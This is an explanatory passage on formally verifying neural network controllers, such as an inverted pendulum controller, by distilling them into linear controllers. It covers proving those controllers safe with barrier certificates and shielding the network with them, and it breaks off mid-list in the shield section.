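# Verifying neural network controllers by distilling them into linear controllers, and why this fails when objectives are complex

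## Controllers, closed loops and proofs of safety

A controller is a rule that takes the measured state of a physical system and returns an action, such as a torque, a steering angle or a braking force. Control engineers traditionally write these rules as short formulas, but researchers now also train neural networks as controllers. A trained network can outperform a formula, but its behaviour depends on thousands of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading them whether a robot will stay upright or a car will stay in its lane.

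One way around this is to fit a simple linear controller to the network's behaviour, prove that controller safe, and let it take over whenever the network's next action would leave the region the proof covers. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill et al., 2019) used this method on fifteen control problems and obtained a verified substitute for each. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) reported that the method failed on a pendulum, one of the simplest systems in the field, once the network's training rewarded movement as well as safety.

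### The inverted pendulum

An inverted pendulum is a rod that stands on a pivot and falls over unless something pushes it back. Its state consists of two numbers, the angle η from upright and the angular velocity ω. The action u is a torque at the pivot. The dynamics are the equations that give the rate of change of the state for each state and action. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, measures the angle from the hanging position; measuring it from upright flips the sign of gravity's term, which gives

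m l² · (angular acceleration) = m g l sin η − b ω + u

for a rod of length l with mass m at its end, gravity g and friction b. Gravity's term has the same sign as η, so the further the rod leans, the harder gravity pulls it over.

A frictionless pendulum with g/l = 10 has angular acceleration 10 sin η + u, where η is the angle from upright and u is the torque, measured by the angular acceleration it causes. For small angles, sin η is close to η in radians, so the acceleration is approximately 10η + u, which is linear. The error from replacing sin η with η is 2% at 20° and 57% at 90°.

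A digital controller acts at fixed intervals. Zhu and colleagues use a time step of 0.01 seconds, hold the action constant during the step, and compute the next state by Euler's method, which adds the current rate of change times the length of the step. With a prime for the next value,

η′ = η + 0.01ω

ω′ = ω + 0.01(10η + u).

Euler's method can approximate strongly nonlinear dynamics poorly, as Zhu and colleagues note, and finer schemes exist. A proof about the stepped model applies only to that model, so the gap between the model and the real machine needs separate treatment.

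A linear controller computes u = k₁η + k₂ω, sometimes plus a constant. The weights k₁ and k₂, called gains, form a row K, so the rule is u = Kx, where x = (η, ω) is the state. A neural controller replaces the weighted sum with a network that has the same input and output. Its weights usually come from reinforcement learning. The network acts in a simulator, a reward function scores each state and action (for instance, with a penalty when the rod falls), and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected total reward. The pendulum and either kind of controller form a closed loop, because each action changes the state from which the controller computes the next action.

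### When a linear loop settles

The two update equations have the form x′ = Ax + Bu, where A has the rows (1, 0.01) and (0.1, 1), and B is the column (0, 0.01). Substituting u = Kx gives

x′ = (A + BK)x.

Each step multiplies the state by the same matrix M = A + BK, so the state after t steps is Mᵗx₀, which makes linear loops easy to analyse. An eigenvalue of M is a number λ for which some direction v satisfies Mv = λv, so a state along v is multiplied by λ at every step. With two distinct eigenvalues, every state is a sum of two parts, one along each direction, and after t steps each part has been multiplied by its own λᵗ. If both eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value, both parts shrink towards zero and the pendulum comes to rest upright. If one is larger than 1 in absolute value, the pendulum moves away from upright from almost every starting state. Complex eigenvalues come in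 pairs and rotate the state as they scale it, so the pendulum swings. The Boston University lecture notes *Control System Theory* give the general condition that a discrete-time loop settles when all eigenvalues lie inside the unit disk.

Five controllers on the round-number pendulum cover the main cases.

| Controller | Eigenvalues of A + BK | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 1.032 and 0.968 | falls; the lean doubles about every 22 steps |
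| u = −12.05η − 5.87ω | 0.996 and 0.945 | returns to upright without swinging |
| u = −20η − 2ω | 0.99 ± 0.03i, absolute value 0.990 | swings about upright, less each time |
| u = −20η | 1 ± 0.032i, absolute value 1.0005 | swings, a little more each time |
| u = −20η − 250ω | 0.9996 and −1.50 | jumps from side to side with growing force |

Zhu and colleagues' search found the gains −12.05 and −5.87 for their own pendulum, but the eigenvalues here are for the round-number pendulum. The controller u = −20η has no velocity term, and no choice of angle gain alone makes the pendulum settle. In continuous time it would swing forever at constant amplitude; the slow growth comes from Euler's method. The last row illustrates a warning in *Control System Theory* that a digital controller cannot use arbitrarily high velocity gains. The controller holds each correction for a full time step, so a strong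 enough correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove.

Real systems are also subject to disturbances that the model leaves out. Xiong and Jagannathan add a disturbance w to each step, x′ = Mx + w, and assume only that w lies within known bounds. They note that w can also include the error from approximating nonlinear dynamics with linear ones, so the proof still holds for the nonlinear system if the bounds are wide enough to cover that error.

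### The safety question

Zhu and colleagues let the pendulum start at any angle between −20° and 20°, with any angular velocity between −20° and 20° per second. A state is unsafe if the angle reaches 90° or the angular velocity reaches 90° per second, in either direction. The loop is safe if no allowed start leads to an unsafe state at any later time, under any allowed disturbance.

The eigenvalue test does not answer this question, because a loop can leave the permitted states before it settles. Under u = −20η − 2ω, the pendulum always returns to upright in the linear model. But when it is released at rest from 80°, its angular velocity exceeds the permitted 90° per second after 13 steps. A permitted starting state can therefore lead to a forbidden one, which is why the set of all permitted states usually cannot serve as the basis of a proof.

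Simulation can test only some of the infinitely many starting states and disturbance sequences, and each run covers only a finite time. For example, a six-second simulation of the stepped model with u = −20η, started at 20° and 20° per second, shows no violation, but the angular velocity passes the limit at about six and a half seconds. A longer run would catch this violation, but no single run length is enough for every loop.

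Zhu and colleagues tightened the limit on the angle to 23° and ran a trained neural controller in simulation 1000 times, for 5000 steps (50 seconds) each. It failed in 60 runs, which is enough to show that it is unsafe under that limit. The networks for seven of their other benchmarks never failed in 1000 runs, but this is much weaker evidence that they are safe, because a controller that fails once in a thousand runs on average has a 37% chance of passing such a test. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), likewise distinguishes falsification, which searches for a run that breaks the requirement and gives no guarantee if it finds none, from verification, which has to cover all runs.

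### Reachable sets, invariants and barriers

A safety proof has to treat whole sets of states at once. The reachable set at step t contains every state the loop can be in at that step, from any allowed start and under any allowed disturbances. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe set, the loop is safe. Manganaris and colleagues also describe working backwards from the unsafe states to find every state that could lead to them. For a linear loop, computing the reachable sets takes little compute. The disturbance-free part of the reachable set is the starting set multiplied by Mᵗ, and the disturbances add a sum of terms of the form Mⁱw.

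Checking one step after another covers only as many steps as someone computes. An inductive invariant removes the time limit. It is a set of states that meets three conditions, which Zhu and colleagues label as follows:

- *Init*: it contains every starting state.
- *Safe*: it contains no unsafe state.
- *Induction*: from any state in it, one step of the closed loop leads to a state that is also in it.

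The loop starts inside the set and no step leads out, so it never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs.

Such a proof can require very little when the pendulum has only one state variable. Tedrake considers friction so heavy that the torque sets the velocity instead of the acceleration, which means the angle alone describes the state. Suppose that one step of 0.1 seconds takes the angle to η′ = 1.1η + 0.1u + w, where w is a gust of at most 1° either way. The linear controller u = −2η turns this into η′ = 0.9η + w. The candidate invariant is the interval from −20° to 20°. It contains all the starting angles, so *Init* holds, and it stays clear of 90°, so *Safe* holds. An angle of at most 20° shrinks to at most 18°, and the gust adds at most 1°, so the next angle is at most 19° and still inside the interval. *Induction* therefore holds, and the pendulum is safe for all time.

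If the gusts can reach 3°, the angle can go from 20° to 21°, and *Induction* fails. The pendulum is still safe, which can be proved with a wider interval that extends to 30° on each side, because from 30° the angle goes to at most 27° + 3° = 30°. The same calculation works for any gust up to nearly 9°, with an interval that extends ten times the size of the gust on each side of 0°. A steady push of more than 9° per step eventually drives the rod past 90°. So a candidate can fail even when the loop is safe, and whoever attempts the proof must then look for a better one.

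In more than one dimension, the search needs a way to describe candidate sets. A barrier certificate is a function E of the state, and the invariant is the set of states where E ≤ 0. Zhu and colleagues look for a polynomial E with E > 0 on every unsafe state, E ≤ 0 on every starting state, and E(x′) ≤ E(x) for every step of the loop. The last condition means E never rises during a run, so a run that starts with E ≤ 0 stays in the invariant.

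For the full two-variable pendulum under u = −20η − 2ω, without disturbance, a certificate fits on one line:

E = 12η² + 2ηω + ω² − 6000.

On the starting set, E is largest at the corner where both variables equal 20, and there it is exactly 0. The states with E ≤ 0 form an ellipse that extends to 23.4° in angle and 80.9° per second in angular velocity, so it does not overlap the unsafe set. One step changes E by −0.19η² + 0.002ηω − 0.0188ω², which is never positive because the middle term is too small to outweigh the other two. This proves that the linear model never reaches the unsafe set from the starting set.

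The certificate cannot prove that the pendulum obeys a stricter rule, that the angle must not pass 23°, because the ellipse extends to 23.4°. The pendulum does obey this rule, since it never leans beyond 21° from any allowed start, and another function might prove it. Zhu and colleagues note that a system may likewise be safe even if their verifier, which searches a fixed family of polynomials, finds no invariant in that family.

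The condition that E never rises is also stricter than safety requires. In the one-variable example, E = η² − 400 describes the interval from −20° to 20°, which is an invariant under gusts of 1°. But a gust that hits the upright rod raises E from −400 to −399, which violates the condition. The strictness is useful in practice because any average of two functions that satisfy the conditions also satisfies them, so fast convex solvers can search for E.

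### Why the same proof is hard for a neural network

The three conditions don't depend on linearity, so they apply equally to a pendulum under a neural controller. But they are hard to check, especially *Induction*, which must hold for every state in the set.

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and return it if it is positive (the unit is "on") or return zero if it is not ("off"). Wherever the on-off pattern of the units stays the same, the network is a linear controller plus a constant, and each change of pattern brings a different linear controller. The network that Zhu and colleagues trained for the 23° pendulum has two hidden layers, of 240 and 200 units. If these are ReLU units, each one in the first layer switches on or off along a line in the plane of angles and velocities, and 240 lines can divide a plane into as many as 28,921 regions.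 The second layer divides these further. A single matrix M no longer describes the loop, so the one-line calculation above has to succeed in every region that the invariant touches.

Exact reachable sets fragment in the same way. A set that straddles a boundary between regions splits into pieces that move differently, and the pieces can split again at the next step. If each piece straddles only one boundary at each step, one set can become about a million in twenty steps, which is a fifth of a second for the pendulum.

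Verification tools therefore usually replace the exact set with an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains it. This is sound because if the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the exact set. But each step starts from the enlarged set of the step before, so the excess accumulates, which is known as the wrapping effect. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) attributes the excess to the shape chosen for the over-approximating sets and to the approximations made in computing how the dynamics and the network transform a set.

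The shape used to enclose the reachable states can make a safety proof fail, even without a network. The ellipse proves the loop u = −20η − 2ω safe, but the proof fails if the reachable set after each step is enclosed in a box, with one range for the angle and one for the velocity. The box contains every combination of values in the two ranges, including many that the loop can't produce. For example, it pairs the largest lean with the largest outward velocity, although the rod has stopped moving outward by the time it leans furthest. The true states shrink by about 1% per step on average, but the box soon grows by about 2.3% per step. After 41 steps, less than half a second, it overlaps the unsafe set.

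For a linear loop, a tool can compute Mᵗ first and draw the box once, at the end, so that no excess carries over. A neural loop has no such matrix, so a tool has to build a new surrounding set at every step. Earlier methods passed plain intervals through the network, and *ReachNN* (2019) criticizes them for accumulating excess, because intervals lose the dependencies between state variables at each control step. Manganaris and colleagues add that a network's true output set is often non-convex or in several parts, which a box fits badly. Finer shapes and smaller starting sets reduce the excess but require more computation. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) still listed how to limit the accumulation over many steps first among its open questions.

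The unlimited time horizon makes all of this harder. Many results for neural controllers hold for a stated number of steps. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024), for example, extends the horizon in phases during training, and each phase has to preserve safety at all the earlier steps as well as the new one. A guarantee for all time requires an invariant, and for a loop with a neural controller there may be no ellipse or other simple shape that works. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) trains a second network to define the candidate set. A verifier then has to check *Induction* with two networks in the problem instead of one.

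In 2019, Zhu and colleagues found the leading neural network verifiers ineffective for systems with complex dynamics over an unlimited time horizon. They therefore used the network only to generate example actions, and fitted to these a controller simple enough to verify. Tools for proving properties of networks directly have improved since then.

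## Fitting a linear controller to a neural network and proving it safe

Zhu and colleagues use distillation, which means fitting a simpler controller (the student) to the actions of the trained network (the teacher). Distillation only requires computing the teacher's action in a given state, so the network's size and internal structure don't matter.

In the simplest case, the student is a single linear controller u = Kx, which has two gains for the pendulum. The stated goal is to find the controller closest to the teacher among those a verifier can prove safe. Searching that set directly is hard because nobody knows whether a controller belongs to it until a proof succeeds. Zhu and colleagues therefore first fit a student using an objective that discourages unsafe behaviour, then try to prove it safe. If the proof fails, they fit again, if necessary with different controllers for different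 parts of the state space.

Zhu and colleagues chose a linear student because they hypothesize that a linear controller may be able to keep a system out of its unsafe states even when it is too crude to do its job well. They cite earlier experiments in which a robot under a linear controller could stand up but could not learn to walk efficiently.

### The fitting objective

To score a candidate K, the procedure runs the student in the simulator for a fixed number of steps. Such a run is called a rollout. At every state x along the way, the procedure also computes N(x), the action the network would have taken there, but it doesn't carry this action out. Each state then receives a score:

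d(x) = −(Kx − N(x))² if x is safe

d(x) = −MAX if x is unsafe

MAX is a large constant. A rollout's score is the sum over its states, and the fitting procedure searches for the K with the highest average score over many rollouts. A perfect copy of a teacher that never fails would score zero.

If MAX is too small, the search could rank a student that keeps the pendulum up, but in a different way from the teacher, below one that lets it fall. With MAX = 10, for example, a student whose action differs from the teacher's by 5 loses 25 points at that step, which is more than MAX. Even a very large MAX doesn't rule out unsafe students, because it only lowers an average score, and a student that fails from a few rare starting states may lose almost nothing.

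In the detailed description of their algorithm, Zhu and colleagues use the distance without squaring it. This gives less weight to the few states where the student and teacher differ greatly, but the method is otherwise the same.

### Why the student is scored on its own states

A simpler method is to record the teacher's states and actions and fit the gains to them. For a linear student this is ordinary least squares, which has a closed-form solution, but the recordings contain only the states that the teacher visits.

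Suppose the teacher behaves exactly like u = −12.05η − 5.87ω on the round-number pendulum. The eigenvalues of this loop are 0.996 and 0.945, so after one second the faster-shrinking part of the state has dropped to about 0.4% of its initial size. From then on, practically every recorded state lies on the line ω = −0.373η, where the teacher's action equals −9.86η. A student with gains −9.86 and 0 matches the teacher exactly on this line, but it can't hold the pendulum up. Gravity contributes 10η and the student's action cancels only 9.86η of it, so from almost any start the lean eventually doubles about every 186 steps. The data that could distinguish the student from the teacher come from the first second of each recording, which is only 2% of a 50-second run.

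The error appears when the student controls the pendulum. The pendulum starts to fall and drifts towards the line ω = +0.373η, where the teacher would apply −14.24η but the student applies −9.86η. The student therefore loses points at every step, even before the pendulum reaches an unsafe state.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes a general version of the problem, in which a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. If a student errs with probability ε on the states the teacher visits, its total cost can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε. This is because a single mistake can take the student to states that were not in its training data, where it may keep making mistakes until the run ends. For a run of 5000 steps and one error in a thousand, T²ε is 25,000, which guarantees nothing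 because the whole run can't cost more than 5000.

If the student instead has error rate ε on the states it visits itself, the excess is at most cTε, where c is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. With the same numbers this is 5c, which is small when the teacher recovers quickly. Errors also compound in the pendulum, but these figures don't apply there because the theorem counts discrete mistakes, and a linear student differs at least slightly from a network in almost every state.

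Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm runs the current student, records what the teacher would have done in the states the student reached, adds these records to all the earlier ones and fits again. Zhu and colleagues also run the student, but they score each candidate on new rollouts instead of accumulating a dataset. In both methods, a single least-squares fit no longer solves the whole problem, because changing the gains also changes the states on which they are judged. Ross and colleagues point out that this makes the problem non-convex even when the error measure is convex, so a search can get stuck at a local optimum.

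### The random search

Zhu and colleagues use random search, which needs only the scores of rollouts and no derivatives. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, describe the basic procedure and note that it is at least fifty years old. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw a random direction in the space of gains.
2. Move the current gains a small distance along this direction, and the same distance the opposite way, to get two candidates.
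3. Run rollouts with both candidates and compute their scores.
4. Move the current gains towards the better candidate, by an amount proportional to the difference in score.

The one-variable pendulum from the previous section, without gusts, has only one gain to search for. Its angle changes according to η′ = 1.1η + 0.1u, and the student is u = kη. Suppose the teacher returns −2η and each rollout has three states, starting at 10°. The search starts at k = 0 and tries k = 0.5 and k = −0.5. With k = 0.5, the angle grows from 10° to 11.5° and then 13.2°, and the score is −2545. With k = −0.5, it grows only to 10.5° and then 11.0°, and the score is −747.

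The update divides the difference in score by the size of the perturbation and multiplies the result by a learning rate. With a rate of 0.0001, this changes k by 0.0001 × (−2545 + 747)/0.5 = −0.36. The next round takes k to about −0.63, and further rounds bring it close to −2. The candidate k = 0.5 scores lower because its actions are further from the teacher's and because it lets the rod lean further, which enlarges every later disagreement.

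With more than one gain, a single round tests only one direction, which may be a poor one, so Mania and colleagues average over several directions per round. They also note that the update is, on average, the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the objective. This smoothing helps because the penalty makes the score jump whenever a small change in the gains pushes one more state over the safety limit.

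Zhu and colleagues start with all gains at zero, which means no control. On the round-number pendulum, a rod released at rest from 20° then exceeds the permitted angular velocity in less than half a second. The penalty therefore dominates at first, and the search mainly favours gains that keep the pendulum within its limits for longer. Once most rollouts are safe, the search starts to choose between candidates by how closely they resemble the teacher.

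### The fitted pendulum controller

For their pendulum, Zhu and colleagues obtained

u = −12.05η − 5.87ω.

A positive angle means the rod leans right, and a positive angular velocity means it is moving right. When both are positive, both terms are negative, so the controller pushes hard to the left.

When the rod leans right but is swinging back, the angle and velocity terms have opposite signs and partly cancel. The push is zero when the return speed, in degrees per second, is about twice the lean in degrees. If the rod returns faster than this, the velocity term outweighs the angle term, and the controller pushes to the right and slows the rod down.

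The angle gain also has to be large enough. On the round-number pendulum, gravity adds 10η to the acceleration and the controller subtracts 12.05η, leaving a net pull of 2.05η towards upright. With an angle gain of −9, the net pull would be away from upright, and no velocity gain could make the pendulum settle there. Zhu and colleagues' pendulum has its own mass and length, so its margin is different, but the same check needs only the two gains and the equations of motion.

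### What the rollouts leave open

The penalty applies only to unsafe states reached during a sampled rollout. With six-second rollouts, the controller u = −20η from the previous section would never incur the penalty, although it can break the velocity limit half a second after a rollout ends.

A fitted linear controller therefore still has to be proved safe, even if none of its rollouts was unsafe. Xiong and Jagannathan later measured how often this succeeds. They trained a neural network to control a pendulum, with a reward for safety alone, and fitted 50 linear controllers to it. Zhu and colleagues' verification tool proved 35 of them safe. The other 15 may have been unsafe, or the tool may have failed to find a proof. A 70% success rate is good enough in practice if one can refit after a failure. Assuming the attempts are independent, three in a row would all fail less than 3% of the time.

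### The search for a barrier certificate

To prove a fitted student safe, Zhu and colleagues look for a polynomial E that meets the three barrier-certificate conditions from the previous section.

They begin with a template, a polynomial whose coefficients are still unknown. For two state variables and degree 2, the template is

E = c₁η² + c₂ηω + c₃ω² + c₄η + c₅ω + c₆.

Because the gains are already fixed, the next state x′ is a known function of x, and all three conditions are linear in the unknown coefficients. If the gains were also unknown, the conditions would contain products of gains and coefficients, and the search would no longer be convex. This is a practical reason to fit the controller before looking for the proof.

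Each condition requires some polynomial to be non-negative, either everywhere or on a given set. This is hard to decide in general, but a polynomial written as a sum of squares is clearly non-negative. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) describes the standard way to look for such a form, which is to write the polynomial as mᵀWm, where m is a vector of the monomials up to half the polynomial's degree and W is a symmetric matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such W has no negative eigenvalues. Finding that W is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem that has efficient solvers.

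When a condition has to hold only on a given set, the solver also searches for multipliers. On the starting set, for example, 400 − η² and 400 − ω² are both non-negative, so a polynomial is non-negative there if it equals a sum of squares plus each of these two expressions times a non-negative multiplier. In general the multipliers are themselves sums of squares, but constants are sometimes enough.

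They are enough for the certificate in the previous section, E = 12η² + 2ηω + ω² − 6000, which proves the controller u = −20η − 2ω safe on the linear pendulum without disturbance. The whole proof takes four identities, with angles in degrees:

- *Init*: −E = 13(400 − η²) + 2(400 − ω²) + (η − ω)²
- *Safe*, for the angle limit: E = 11(η² − 8100) + (η + ω)² + 83,100
- *Safe*, for the velocity limit: E = (11/12)(ω² − 8100) + 12(η + ω/12)² + 1425
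- *Induction*: E(x) − E(x′) = 0.189η² + 0.0178ω² + 0.001(η − ω)²

On the starting set, 400 − η² and 400 − ω² are both at least zero, so every term on the right of the *Init* identity is non-negative and E can't be positive. If the angle has reached 90° in either direction, η² − 8100 is at least zero, so E is at least 83,100. If the angular velocity has reached its limit, E is at least 1425. The last identity has only squares on the right, so E never rises. Anyone can check the four lines by multiplying them out. The solver finds the numbers in them, including the coefficients of E.

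For *Induction*, m consists of η and ω, and W has the rows (0.19, −0.001) and (−0.001, 0.0188). Both of its eigenvalues are positive.

*Data-Driven Safety Verification using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes* (2025) states that the technique requires polynomial inequalities describing the starting set and the unsafe set, and that the user must choose the degree of E in advance. The pendulum's sets easily meet the first requirement because they are bounded by fixed limits on each variable.

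The next state must also be a polynomial function of the current one, but the real pendulum's is not, because the gravity term contains a sine. Zhu and colleagues replace such expressions with their Taylor expansions. The first two terms for the sine are η − η³/6, with η in radians. This approximation is off by about 0.01% at 20° and 7.5% at 90°. As with the linear model, the disturbance bounds have to cover this error.

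A sum-of-squares search can also miss a valid certificate, because some polynomials, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are never negative but can't be written as sums of squares. Perhaps more often, the search fails because the template is too small to contain a suitable E.

### Choosing the degree

Zhu and colleagues tested templates of different degrees on the pendulum. Their tool found no proof within two hours with a template of degree 2, but verification took only 22.6 seconds with degree 4.

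The smaller template took longer, even though a solver handles six unknown coefficients almost instantly. Most of the two hours presumably went into repeated attempts with new candidates. The larger template allowed a shape that fitted, so the tool could stop searching.

The two degrees differ mainly in the shapes they allow. A quadratic E gives an ellipse, which fits the square of starting states loosely. For example, a circle through the square's corners extends to 28.3° in angle. The quartic curve η⁴ + ω⁴ = 320,000 passes through the same corners but extends only to 23.8°, because it follows the sides of the square more closely. Curves of degree 4 can therefore fit into tighter spaces. They also include every ellipse as a special case, so in principle any proof that works with a quadratic E also works with a quartic template.

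*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes using a larger template as a common remedy when no certificate is found. In its example, a system with one state variable and random disturbances, a polynomial template of degree 3 guaranteed a safety probability of only 0.006. Degree 6 raised the guarantee to 0.108 for the same system, so the improvement came entirely from the proof. The paper also proposes combining several low-degree polynomials instead of using a single complicated one.

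The computation needed for a higher degree grows with the number of state variables. With two variables, a general polynomial has 6 coefficients at degree 2 and 15 at degree 4. With fifteen variables, the size of the car platoon that Xiong and Jagannathan use as a benchmark, it has 136 at degree 2 and 3876 at degree 4. The matrices W grow as well.

Zhu and colleagues found verified controllers for their own fifteen benchmarks in times ranging from under a minute to about twenty minutes. Xiong and Jagannathan later ran the same tool on twenty benchmarks, including larger systems made by stacking several copies of a smaller one. The tool found no verified controller within an hour on thirteen of them. Xiong and Jagannathan attribute this to the barrier method, which they say scales poorly on linear systems with disturbances, but a timeout alone doesn't show whether the fitting or the proof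 caused it. The two sets of results are compatible, since the tool was fast on the systems its developers reported and slow or unsuccessful on many of the larger ones.

### Why not train a linear controller directly?

The neural network may seem unnecessary if the goal is a safe linear controller, since random search could adjust the controller's two gains to maximise the reward directly.

Zhu and colleagues answer with a test in which the controller's action had to stay between −1 and 1. They failed to train a linear controller directly under this limit, but a neural network learned to control the system. By imitating the network, they found a linear controller that also met the limit.

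Imitation found a suitable linear controller in this test, so the linear form can't explain why direct training failed. A plausible reason imitation succeeded is that a teacher gives the search more information. A reward for safety alone, such as the one Xiong and Jagannathan use, is meant to penalise only states outside the safe region. All gains that keep the sampled rollouts safe therefore receive the same score, which gives the search no basis for choosing among them. The distance to a teacher's actions still varies among these gains, so it can continue to guide the search.

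But a single failure is weak evidence of how often direct training fails, because the outcome depends on the reward, the learning rate and the random numbers used. Mania and colleagues trained linear controllers directly on six simulated locomotion tasks, using an improved version of random search, and reached high rewards on all of them. Their controllers for a simulated humanoid averaged more than 11,500 points, the highest reward reported at the time, whereas standing still earned about 5000. This also weakens the example Zhu and colleagues used to motivate their hypothesis, since it shows that a linear controller can do more than stand.

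The same experiments show that direct training can be unreliable. Mania and colleagues repeated the training with 100 different random seeds, the numbers that start the random generator. About 70% of the runs succeeded on five of the tasks, but only 20% succeeded on the sixth, a two-legged walker. On several tasks, the search also tended to settle on controllers that made the robot stand still, because the reward included a bonus for every time step on which the robot had not fallen. Mania and colleagues had to remove this bonus during training to get the robot to move.

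Imitating the network may have another benefit, even where direct training works. Zhu and colleagues expect that a linear controller fitted to the network will have to override the network less often than an unrelated one would. The limited-action test doesn't check this, because it compares only whether each method finds a controller.

Both methods choose the gains by trial and error in a simulator. But the safety proof already requires the equations of motion, and control engineers have long computed linear controllers from such equations without any training.

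## When a proof about the linear controller says something about the network

A safety proof for the student covers only the student, so it isn't enough for engineers who want to keep the network because it usually performs better. Zhu and colleagues say that the proof does not automatically carry over, since the network may behave in ways that the simpler controller doesn't reproduce. In eight of their fifteen benchmarks, the network violated the safety requirement in simulation, although the student fitted to it had been proved safe.

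There are two ways to connect the proof to the network. A shield lets the linear controller take over from the network when necessary, and a mismatch bound limits how far the network's actions can differ from the linear controller's. How well either works depends on the sense in which the linear controller is faithful to the network.

### What "faithful" can mean

A student can be faithful in three senses:

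- *Close in action*: in the same state, the student and the network return nearly the same action.
- *Close in trajectory*: from the same start, the two closed loops pass through nearly the same states at the same times.
- *Same verdict*: either both closed loops are safe or neither is.

*Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) measures the first two separately. Action discrepancy is the largest difference between the two controllers' actions over a fixed number of steps, and trajectory discrepancy is the largest distance between the two systems' states over those steps.

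A made-up system with one state variable shows how much these senses can differ. Its state x follows x′ = 1.1x + u, so it grows by 10% per step without control. The system is unsafe when x is above 1 or below −1.

Suppose the teacher applies u = −0.101x and the student applies u = −0.099x. Their actions differ by 2%, and in permitted states never by more than 0.002. But the teacher's loop is x′ = 0.999x, which shrinks the state, while the student's is x′ = 1.001x, which grows it. Starting from 0.5, the student's state leaves the permitted range when it passes 1 after 694 steps, while the teacher's never does. A short test wouldn't reveal this, because after 100 steps the states are only 0.45 for the teacher and 0.55 for the student.

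The teacher and student can also both be safe even though their actions and trajectories differ. Suppose the teacher's job is to keep the system moving, and it sends every positive state to −0.9 and every negative state to 0.9. (A network can only approximate the jump at zero, using a steep slope.) The student applies u = −0.6x, which halves the state at every step until the system is practically at rest. Both loops are safe. If the teacher sent positive states to −1.1 and negative states to 1.1 instead, it would be unsafe from the first step, but the student's proof would not change, because it doesn't depend on the teacher.

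Zhu and colleagues' benchmarks lie between these extremes. They measured the average number of steps a system takes to reach a steady state. For a DC motor, the student took 12.2 steps and the shielded network 11.9. For a self-driving car, the student took 514 and the shielded network 146.

### How small action errors grow

In the first example, the error in the action is proportional to the state, so the error grows with the deviation it causes. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study how bad this can get. In their setting, the learner has recordings of a teacher but doesn't know the system's dynamics and can't try out the student before using it.

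Earlier bounds, such as those of Ross and colleagues, are more favorable, but they count discrete mistakes. Simchowitz and colleagues use a simple learning problem to show that this count is useless for continuous actions. A learner given n exact samples of a function whose slope is at most 1 can reduce its average error to about 1/n. In the worst case, though, it almost never returns exactly the right value, so every step counts as a mistake, however small the error.

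Their main theorem concerns systems whose state settles both without any control and under the teacher. For some families of these systems, any smooth, deterministic student has an extra cost that grows at least like 1.05ᴴ times the smallest achievable error on the teacher's own states, where H is the number of steps. For 100 steps, the factor is about 130. The growth stops only at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the student is.

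The proof centers on two linear systems, each with two state variables. The argument is short when the construction's parameter is at its largest value, which is the case described here. The teacher's recordings contain only states in which the first variable is zero, and in those states the two systems and their teachers are indistinguishable. A linear student that matches the recordings also needs a gain a for the first variable, which the recordings don't determine. In one system, each step multiplies that variable by 1.5 + a, so it shrinks only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5. In the other, the factor is a − 0.875, so a must be between −0.125 and 1.875. These ranges don't overlap, so no gain works for both systems. Even the best compromise lets the first variable grow by about 19% per step in both, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 5 after 50 steps.

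Simchowitz and colleagues trained a network to imitate the teacher on a nonlinear system built from this pair. During training, the network's error on held-out recordings fell, but it performed worse in actual runs. Random actions did better than any of the learned controllers, because the system settles by itself unless something destabilises it.

An inverted pendulum is unstable, meaning it doesn't settle by itself. For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove the stronger result that the extra cost can grow like 2ᴴ, whatever form the student takes. But for a run of 5000 steps, the theorem requires at least 74 state variables, so it doesn't apply to a pendulum with two.

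Distillation also falls outside the assumptions of both theorems, because the designers know the equations of motion and can run the student in the simulator. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner who knows the dynamics can avoid the problem by considering only students that make the closed loop stable, although the search may be slow.

For such students they prove a reassuring bound. Suppose that deviations in the student's loop shrink by a factor ρ at each step, and that the student's action changes by at most L times any change in the state. If the cost changes no faster than the state and action do, the student's extra cost is at most

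C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times the total action error on the teacher's states. The constant C is 1 for a system with one variable. For x′ = 1.1x + u, the student u = −0.6x has ρ = 0.5 and a multiplier of 5.2. The student u = −0.15x has ρ = 0.95 and a multiplier of 43. For u = −0.099x there is no such bound, since its deviations grow.

If a stable student's actions are close to the network's, its trajectories are therefore also close to the network's on average. Closeness on average is not enough to establish safety, because rare failures barely change an average.

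Havens and Hu (2021), in *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies*, fit a linear controller to demonstrations and ensure stability by requiring every eigenvalue of A + BK to be smaller than 1 in absolute value. The gains that meet this condition don't form a convex set, but a change of variables makes the constraint convex without excluding any stable controller. They warn that without the constraint, it may take many demonstrations before the fitted controller stabilises the system. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that, in experiments with neural students on a linear system, stability constraints helped most when demonstrations were few and when the teacher's own loop was barely stable, like the loop x′ = 0.999x above.

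### Letting the student take over

The shield of Zhu and colleagues avoids the question of closeness. It needs the student, the student's inductive invariant and a model of the system. At every step it does the following:

1. Compute the network's action and use the model to predict the next state.
2. If the predicted state lies in the invariant, apply the network's action.
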